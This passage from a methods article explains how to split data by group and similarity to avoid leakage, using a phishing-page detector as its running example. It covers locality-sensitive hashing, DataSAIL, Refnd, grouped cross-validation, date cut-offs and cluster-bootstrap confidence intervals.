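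Comparing every pair of pages takes too long for a large dataset such as PhreshPhish, whose roughly 617,000 pages form about 190 billion pairs. Dalton and colleagues use locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts pages into bins so that similar pages often share a bin. They then compare each test page only with the training pages in its bins, and discard it if it is too close to any of them. Taken literally, their printed pseudocode mistakenly adds the training pages it finds to the test set, so anyone repeating the method should follow the description in the text.

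One common form of the hashing draws random flat boundaries through the space of pages and notes on which side of each a page lies. If θ is the angle between two pages' lists, one boundary leaves them on the same side with probability 1 − θ/π. With b boundaries per set of bins and L independent sets, the chance that two pages share at least one bin is

1 − [1 − (1 − θ/π)^b]^L.

With b = 8 and L = 10, the probability that the program compares two pages is 97% if their cosine similarity is 0.9 and 10% if it is 0.2. It therefore skips most of the useless comparisons but also misses about 3% of the close pairs.

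#### DataSAIL and Refnd

DataSAIL, the program by Joeres and colleagues, treats splitting as an optimisation problem. It looks for the assignment π of records to folds that minimises

L(π) = Σ sim(x, x′) · κ(x) · κ(x′),

where the sum runs over all pairs x and x′ in different folds. sim is their similarity, and κ is 1 for a single record or the number of records in a cluster. The folds must also have roughly the sizes and class shares that the user asks for. Joeres and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. DataSAIL therefore groups the records into clusters first and assigns whole clusters to folds. In their tests, about 50 clusters already gave good splits, and more than 150 brought no further improvement.

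A low L(π) doesn't guarantee that every test record is far from the training data, because one near copy adds very little to a sum over millions of pairs but still leaks that test record. *Addendum* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2026) contrasts DataSAIL's approach with splits that cap the similarity between any two folds. Scaled so that datasets are comparable, L(π) was 0.047 for DataSAIL's split of the protein benchmark by Bernett and colleagues, and 0.364 for the published split. On another protein collection, PINDER, the published split did better, with 0.007 against DataSAIL's 0.014. Since DataSAIL is designed to minimise L(π), lower values for its splits are weak evidence that its tests are better.

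Refnd instead links any two records whose distance is below a threshold, then forms groups from the links. To avoid comparing all pairs, it uses a search structure that quickly finds records similar to a given one. Lavertu and colleagues tested it on peptides, short chains of amino acids, by predicting how strongly each one inhibits the bacterium *E. coli*. They compared it with a random split and with clusters from MMseqs2, an established tool for protein sequences. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured values, averaged over ten splits of each kind.

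| Split | Linear model | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| MMseqs2 clusters | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

All three splits used training sets of the same size, so Refnd's lower scores can't be due to the records it deletes. The network's lead over the linear model disappears, which suggests that most of that lead came from recognising related peptides. MMseqs2 and Refnd were both meant to keep peptides with more than 50% identical sequence on the same side of the split. MMseqs2 separated many such pairs, and Refnd separated a few because its search is approximate.

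#### Residual overlap and the threshold

Even an exact method leaves similar pairs just below the threshold. *CyberCane* grouped emails with a similarity of 0.90 or more, so two emails with a similarity of 0.89 could still be split between training and test. The measure may also not capture the relevant kind of similarity. In *Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks*, 30% of the test interactions had a nearly identical interface in training, even after a strict split by protein sequence.

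The score also depends on the similarity threshold for grouping molecules. *A Comprehensive Benchmark for RNA 3D Structure-Function Modeling* (2025) reports that, on a dataset with many similar molecules, performance fell as the threshold was lowered. At the highest threshold, a structural similarity of 1, no two molecules were similar enough to be grouped, so the result was about the same as under a random split.

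Lavertu and colleagues recommend basing the threshold on the intended use. The phishing researcher could collect next month's pages, measure how similar each is to its nearest training page, and choose the threshold that gives the test set about the same range of similarity. If half of next month's pages are near copies of known ones, a test set without any near copies would be too hard.

### Assign the groups to folds

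Grouped k-fold cross-validation puts every group in the test data exactly once. A simple way to balance the fold sizes is to sort the groups from largest to smallest and put each in the fold that is smallest so far. With groups of 50, 30, 20, 20, 10, 10 and 10 pages, this gives three folds of 50 pages.

scikit-learn's *GroupKFold* makes such folds and requires at least as many groups as folds. The library's own pages disagree about whether it equalises the number of records or the number of groups, so it is worth printing the size of each fold.

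Folds of equal size can still differ in their share of phishing pages. scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold* keeps the class shares as even as it can without dividing a group, but it can't balance them well if one group contains most of a class. Joeres and colleagues point out that stratification matters even more with similarity clusters, because pages of one class often resemble each other and a program that puts dissimilar pages in different folds may also separate the classes.

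### Add a cut-off date

A detector will be used on pages that appear after it is trained, so a realistic test also splits the data by date. Dalton and colleagues first put the most recent 30% of each class in the test set, then removed near copies. Within each class, every training page is therefore at least as old as every test page, and few near copies remain.

Later traffic contains near copies, however, so scoring them separately is more informative than discarding them. The phishing researcher can sort pages from after a cut-off date into those from known web domains, those from new domains with known kits, and those from new domains with new kits. The researcher can then score the same trained classifier on each group, as with the three classes of protein pairs. The validation data can come from the last few weeks before the cut-off, sorted in the same way.

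### Tune on separate groups

The validation data also need grouping, because developers use them to choose a model's settings, decide when to stop training and set the threshold for an alarm. Without grouping, these choices favour models that recognise kits. Shwartz and colleagues had the same problem with familiar words, and Cavallo and colleagues had it with familiar children. Developers can avoid this by applying the grouped split twice, first to set aside the test groups and then to divide the remaining groups into training and validation.

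Napoli and White (2025), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, go further and make the validation data as unlike the training data as possible. Their method needs no entity labels. It divides the records into two clusters by a network's internal features, while keeping the class shares equal. Across several datasets, models chosen with this split did better on new sources than models chosen with other validation splits. The split might favour models that are too cautious for the browser extension, which will often encounter known kits.

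Information can also cross the split when researchers select features or make altered copies of records before splitting, as in studies that Apicella and colleagues describe. The phishing researcher should use only the training pages to choose the most useful words, and must give any altered copy of a page the same group label as the original.

Setting an alarm threshold takes many legitimate examples. In one experiment with a small validation set, *CyberCane* used five-fold grouped cross-validation on the training data, so that each email was scored by a classifier trained without its group. It then set the threshold so that only the permitted share of legitimate emails scored above it. But grouping doesn't protect a threshold against new kinds of legitimate email. Conventional classifiers with thresholds set for 1% false alarms on older public emails flagged 20 to 23% of the legitimate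 emails in a newer collection.

### When there are few entities

A fifth of the 25 kits is only five. Suppose the detector finds 100%, 100%, 95%, 90% and 20% of the phishing pages from these five kits, with 80 pages from each. Its overall detection rate is 81%, but five different kits could easily have given 95% or 60%.

Grouped cross-validation makes better use of the data, because it tests all 25 kits. Comparing only a few models and fixing most settings in advance is also sensible. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of test cases from 50 recorded conversations between AI agents and users. They set aside ten whole conversations to choose between candidate classifiers. That was the right way to group the cases, but with only ten conversations, chance could determine which of two classifiers with similar performance scored higher.

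With very few entities, the results for each one are more informative than an average, and a permutation test can show whether the score beats chance. If a class occurs in only one entity, the researcher can't run an entity-disjoint test of that class without data from more entities.

### What to report

A confidence interval should reflect the number of entities. The simplest way to get one is to resample whole groups, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

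1. Draw as many groups from the test data as it contains, at random and with replacement, so that some occur twice and others not at all.
2. Take all records of each drawn group, along with the predictions the classifier has already made, and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores is the interval.

For the five kits above, this gives an interval from 50% to 99%, while treating the 400 pages as independent would give 77% to 85%. When the score covers both classes, the researcher should draw phishing kits and legitimate web domains separately, so that every sample contains both. In *CyberCane*, the intervals from resampling groups were about twice as wide as those from treating emails as independent, which corresponds to a design effect of about four. Alve's simulations showed that even the bootstrap interval tends to be too narrow when there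 are very few groups.

The variation over several splits instead shows how much the result depends on which groups happened to be in the test set. Because all the splits reuse the same data, the p-value of 0.002 that Lavertu and colleagues report for each difference between their splits applies only to their peptides.

For the phishing detector, the main results could fit in a small table. The figures are invented.

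| | Random split | New web domains | New kits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Split gap | – | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 95% interval, resampling kits and legitimate web domains | 0.97–0.99 | 0.81–0.91 | 0.61–0.79 |
| Standard deviation over ten splits | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Test pages with a near copy in training | 97% | 41% | 3% |

Next to it, the report should give the number of web domains and kits in each part of the data, the rule that defines a group, any similarity threshold, and the number of records deleted to make the split work. The training sets should be the same size under every split, or the report should give their sizes. It also helps to test one trained classifier on both familiar and new entities, as in the earlier check for underfitting.

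Precision needs particular care, because it depends on how common phishing is:

precision = R·p / [R·p + F·(1 − p)],

where R is recall, F is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of phishing pages. With the threshold set for 90% recall, the best model that Dalton and colleagues tested had a precision of 97% when 24% of the pages were phishing and 9% when 0.05% were. When p differs between splits, recall and the false-alarm rate are easier to compare.

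Publishing each record's group label with the data also helps. Other researchers can then use the same split, or merge two groups if they later discover that both came from one kit.
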